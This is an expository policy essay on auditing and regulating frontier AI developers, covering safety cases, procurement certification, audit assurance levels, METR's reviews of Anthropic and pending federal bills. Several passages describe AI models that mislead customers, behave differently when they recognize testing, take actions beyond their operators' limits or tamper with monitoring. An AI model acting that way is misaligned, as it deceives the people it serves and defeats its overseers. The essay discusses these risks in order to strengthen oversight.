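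Security requirements for AI also face a mathematical limit. Gödel's incompleteness theorem establishes that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends the theorem to AI and proves that no set of guardrails can withstand every prompt designed to make a model break its policy. Adding guardrails therefore cannot satisfy a requirement that a model resist every such prompt. The proof does not establish how many prompts would succeed or how hard they are to find, so good guardrails can still make successful attacks rare. NIST, where Vassilev works, presented the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems (NIST, 2026).

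A regulator could write that approach into a requirement modeled on SI-2, the patching control. The developer would have to look for deceptive behavior in the model, correct it within a set number of days and test the correction. An assessor could check whether the developer had followed the rule, though compliance would not ensure that the model was honest.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI agents during training and testing. Its ten voluntary practices include monitoring agents, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and checking containment before an agent resumes work. An incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. Investigators can look for such actions in the agent's logs without deciding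 whether it meant to deceive anyone.

### Security problems under full compliance

A requirement may be bad even if an assessor can test it. The federal audits could not show whether the rules or the agencies were at fault. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, avoided this problem by assuming perfect compliance and looking for what could still go wrong.

Six researchers divided up three US standards and read them line by line: the Internal Revenue Service's rules for protecting tax data, the payment card industry's data security standard and a standard for the electric grid. They identified 148 security problems, 81 of them in the tax rules. They then showed 49 of the problems, prioritizing the most serious, to four experts who worked with the standards. The experts confirmed 36, considered 10 plausible and rejected three. All four had seen auditors use such standards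 as line-by-line checklists.

Some problems came from missing detail. The tax rules required a review after any "significant change" but did not define "significant" or specify who should do the review. They also let technicians restore a backup without checking whether an attacker had infected it. Other rules were out of date. One required staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down. Without this rule, an organization might have chosen a safer policy.

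The figure of 148 probably overstates the danger, because the researchers assumed that organizations did nothing beyond the standard. At New York City's cyber command, where two of the experts worked, extra defenses such as an automatic alert whenever a new device joined the network removed some of the problems. The study also did not measure how many attacks the standards prevent. Weak enforcement may matter more than bad rules. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) found that the card standard was comprehensive but that its enforcement fell far short of its text.

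A catalog with gaps can still be worth having because it sets minimum requirements. A company that has never restricted access to its model weights, for example, would have to start. A catalog would also let outsiders ask every developer the same questions. Ee and colleagues argue that without one, it is harder to judge whether a developer's measures are complete or to compare developers. In a simpler comparison, they checked the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 against two general frameworks. The gaps they found included monitoring after release and a review before release tied to the results of risk assessments.

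This argument is stronger for protecting weights than for preventing deception, because security controls that pass a modest test still stop some thieves. A company whose model passes a modest honesty test, however, can advertise the result, and if the test stays the same, it also has a reason to train the model to pass.

### Safety cases

The main alternative to a catalog is a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases are common in industries such as nuclear power and rail. The developer chooses the safeguards but must explain why they are sufficient, and an assessor looks for weaknesses in the explanation.

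Suppose a company wants a model to handle refund requests and claims that the model will seriously mislead no more than one customer in 10,000. Its evidence is that the model misled one customer in 1,000 in trials, and that a second model, which checks every answer before it goes out, caught 90 percent of a set of misleading answers. If the checker misses one misleading answer in ten, the rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

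This works only if the checker catches 90 percent of the misleading answers that the first model actually gives. If the checker is a copy of the first model, it may miss those answers, and the rate could stay close to one in 1,000. The company would satisfy a checklist item such as "an automated system reviews every answer" either way. In a safety case, the company has to state the assumption, so an assessor can ask for a test of it. The company would also have to explain why its trials should predict the behavior of a model that might recognize it is being tested.

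The weakness of a safety case is that the developer wants a particular conclusion and chooses the evidence. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated preparing the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

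Safety cases are also harder to compare than lists of controls, because each developer makes different claims about a different system. A regulator reviewing ten safety cases would need people who understand each system well enough to find any assumption that fails.

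## Checking and enforcing requirements on AI companies

FISMA binds federal agencies. It applies to private companies mainly through contracts, when a company runs a system for an agency or sells it a cloud service. A developer that sells nothing to the government can train a very capable model without adopting any SP 800-53 controls. Applying the federal approach to AI companies would therefore require either a new law or the use of the government's power as a customer. The Defense Department has used that power with its suppliers since 2016.

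### Certifying defense contractors

At first, the Defense Department required companies that handled sensitive but unclassified information to adopt security controls based on NIST's standards, but let them certify their own compliance. Schoemaker recounts that auditors examined nine contractors in 2019 and found many controls missing, including some of the most basic. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), reports that some contractors lacked multifactor authentication.

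The department then introduced three grades of assessment: low confidence for a supplier's self-assessment, medium for an official review of its security plan, and high for an on-site inspection. The department also proposed a certification program, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which most suppliers would have needed an on-site audit by an approved private firm before they could bid. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, objected that private auditors would decide who could bid, which he considered the government's job. After 850 public comments, the department cut the number of suppliers that would need an audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

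The department estimated that a self-assessment costs a supplier about $14,300 a year and an outside assessment with certification about $37,000, not counting the cost of the controls themselves. Across some 80,000 suppliers, the difference comes to $1.8 billion a year. But self-assessments were often wrong. In a 2022 survey of 300 suppliers, 70 percent claimed compliance on the basis of a self-assessment, but only 13 percent met the minimum requirements, so at least four in five of those claims must have been false. A survey is weaker evidence than an audit, but the department's own report on 117 suppliers that year also found hundreds of unmet requirements.

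The department's final contracting rule, issued in September 2025, phases certification in. It scheduled self-assessments to start on November 10, 2025. From November 10, 2026, new contracts involving sensitive information would generally require outside certification, with full coverage due in 2028. That timetable put the start of outside certification almost nine years after the underlying controls became mandatory.

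Schoemaker still considers procurement a blueprint for AI, with five known difficulties: matching the rules to the risk, deciding how far to trust suppliers, training the government's own buyers, using private auditors and getting companies to report incidents. He proposes grading AI systems by risk, auditing only the riskier ones and leaving the final decision to an official. He argues that OMB's AI rules at the time had too few grades because they set the same minimum practices for an assembly-line sorting arm and a missile guidance system.

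Procurement may also give the government less power over AI companies than over arms makers. Federal contracts are worth more than $760 billion a year, but only $3.3 billion went to AI in 2022, less than half a percent. A company that makes missile parts has few other customers, while an AI developer that sells mostly to businesses and consumers could decide that a demanding federal contract isn't worth taking.

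### Delays in authorizing cloud services

FedRAMP divides the work as Kendall wanted. A private assessor examines a cloud service and writes a report, and a government official decides whether to authorize the service. Schoemaker thinks private auditors succeeded here because each audit covered one product instead of a whole company. But the program could not keep up with applications, and Mitch and colleagues report that some agencies used services that lacked authorization while they waited.

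The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, began a redesign called FedRAMP 20x in 2025. Providers no longer need an agency sponsor, and automated evidence on a shorter list of security indicators replaces much of the written description of their controls. These changes should shorten the wait, and they will make it harder for a provider to pass by restating a control in the present tense. As with the State Department's iPost program, however, a good score would reflect only the equipment that the automated checks cover.

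### Four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues compared security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that a working regime needs a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, independent verification and a means of enforcement. Regimes that lacked one of these had problems. The electricity industry's own standards body could not compel companies to follow its rules until 2005, when Congress gave it the power to penalize them. The office that enforces health privacy rules on more than a million organizations was at one point down to 60 investigators. The standards for chemical plants became unenforceable when the program lost its legal authority in 2023.

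They then set out four options for securing advanced AI:

- a law that makes security standards mandatory for developers of high-risk models;
- a federal authorization, similar to FedRAMP, for developers that want to sell to the government;
- a certification run by the industry;
- voluntary cooperation between companies and the government.

Mitch and colleagues rate the law highest for security and for likely compliance, and also as the heaviest burden on industry. These ratings are informed judgments. The study covers seven regimes by its own count (its table lists eight) and found too little public data on security performance to establish which kind of regime protects best. IG evaluations of federal agencies have the same gap, so legislators can't use either source to determine how much safety a stricter regime would add.

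Public commenters disagreed about whether cybersecurity is a good model for AI assurance, according to *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024), by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Some rejected the model. Others thought existing cybersecurity practices could already cover AI, partly because they are mature and come with a system for certifying auditors. A third group wanted to extend those practices, for example by paying outsiders who find flaws in AI systems. NTIA concluded that the government should build on existing practices but make some measures mandatory, depending on the risk.

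The Federal Trade Commission could use its existing legal powers to enforce AI developers' safety promises. It has brought cases against companies whose security fell short of their public promises, and in many of them it obtained orders requiring outside audits. But a deception case requires a promise to enforce, which gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less.

### Who audits the developers

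An agency's inspector general (IG) has advantages that an AI company's auditor lacks. Congress funds the IG's office, the law requires an evaluation every year, and the agency generally cannot stop its IG from publishing a bad result, though the agency may then ignore the findings.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a private equivalent for the leading AI developers. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

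| Level | Time and access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; the auditor queries the model and sees a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, staff interviews and some access to the model's workings | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
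| AAL-3 | Several years; full access, with the right to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Some of the contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies and would gain from a demand for audits. Even so, each level comes with a list of what it can miss, which IG ratings lack, and that list makes it harder to sell a three-week test as proof of safety.

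Brundage and colleagues also disagree with Schoemaker's preference for auditing one product at a time. An auditor could correctly find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled but overlook a more dangerous model that only its staff use. The chatbot could also change a week after the audit, when the company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, with yearly or half-yearly reviews of its management, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring in between. A certificate would lapse when the facts it was based on changed.

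The weakest part of the plan is how auditors are paid. At the lower levels, the developer can hire and pay its own auditor, and an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial ties and ban fees that depend on the result, and from AAL-3 upward they would require someone other than the developer to pay. The public would see a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would see the full report. An oversight body could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. A developer that failed its audit would face no automatic penalty, so the result would matter only if customers, insurers or regulators acted on it.

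### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several risk reports by the developer Anthropic, which resemble safety cases. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. They agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

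Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They examined a document but did not test the system, in the terms of the federal assessor's manual. The review was still useful, because examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

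METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used extensive internal data to check what Anthropic had written about AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report.

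The extra access came with more secrecy. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much is missing, which is better than an unmarked gap, but they have to trust METR's account of it. Anthropic's commercial reason may well be sincere, but the redactions prevent other experts from checking the conclusion.

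In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic faced only pressure to revise the public version, which METR expected it to do. METR had no power to restrict the models in the meantime.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Evaluators on site can watch decisions as they happen, which an annual audit cannot do. But the comparison with banks fails on enforcement, because METR's staff work at Anthropic by agreement, while a bank cannot remove its examiners and its regulator can order it to change.

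On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company is to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor its models' safety. The accord is nonbinding and has no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies' deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The companies are therefore due to hire auditors before they have to settle the standards to audit against.

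### Three federal bills and a contract clause

By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for frontier AI before it, none of which had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They differ in who tests the models and what developers must do.

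| Proposal | Who tests | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |

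MONITOR comes closest to the federal authorization to operate because an official would have to approve a model before its release. SAFE AI would have models examined earlier, before a company's own staff use them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after Congress passed the draft.

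The bills would also leave stronger state laws in force. The original July version of the FRONTIER Act would have taken precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter.

If developers can choose and pay their private testers, the testers may again have a financial reason to be lenient. The Defense Department needed private auditors because it had some 80,000 suppliers to check. There are roughly five frontier AI developers, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent. It also warns that a rule requiring tests before release is only as strong as the agency's capacity to carry them out. An understaffed regulator would have to delay releases, as FedRAMP did, or approve models it had barely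 examined.

GSA's AI contract clause of October 2026 instead sets requirements through procurement. Like any contract term, it binds only companies that choose to sell to the government, and they can try to recover the cost of compliance in their prices. After a breach, the government can generally withhold payment or end the contract, and it can sue a supplier that knowingly lied to get paid. These penalties are stronger than any in the White House accord, but contracting staff still have to notice the breach. Controls became mandatory for defense suppliers in 2017, but the Defense Department did not introduce training for its own staff until 2020. If buyers of AI accept suppliers' statements without checking them, they will repeat the mistake that the audit of nine contractors exposed.

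### Will AI make compliance cheaper?

Audit fees are a weak reason for frontier developers to refuse oversight, though companies often object that it costs too much. If each of the six companies in the accord paid $5 million a year, the total would be $30 million, less than 1 percent of Schoemaker's figure of $4 billion a year for the defense program. Delayed releases and leaked secrets could cost these companies far more. Fees matter more to a small firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model, if the law covers such firms.

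Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier answer the cost objection in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. They argue that AI systems will be able to cheaply do much compliance work, such as gathering evidence and drafting reports, so progress in AI will lower the cost of regulating it. They suggest that a law could take effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it, which would reduce the disadvantage to small firms. The drawback is that some of the dangers might arrive before models can do that work, when the rules would not yet be in force.

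Lowering the cost of compliance could also make empty paperwork easier to produce. A language model could now write a plausible entry for each of the benefits office's 287 controls in minutes, including controls that the office had never put in place. An assessor could no longer take a detailed entry as a sign that somebody had looked at the system. If a law's starting date depended on the cost of producing such documents, the law could take effect before the safeguards themselves became cheaper.

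Assessors can also use AI. An AI that compared every entry with scan results and change records could have found the benefits office's late patch. This works when the evidence comes directly from the systems and the company cannot edit it first. AI review is less reliable when a model judges evidence about its own safety. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the risk assessment. Claude may catch errors that the human authors missed, but a hidden flaw in Claude could also affect its review.
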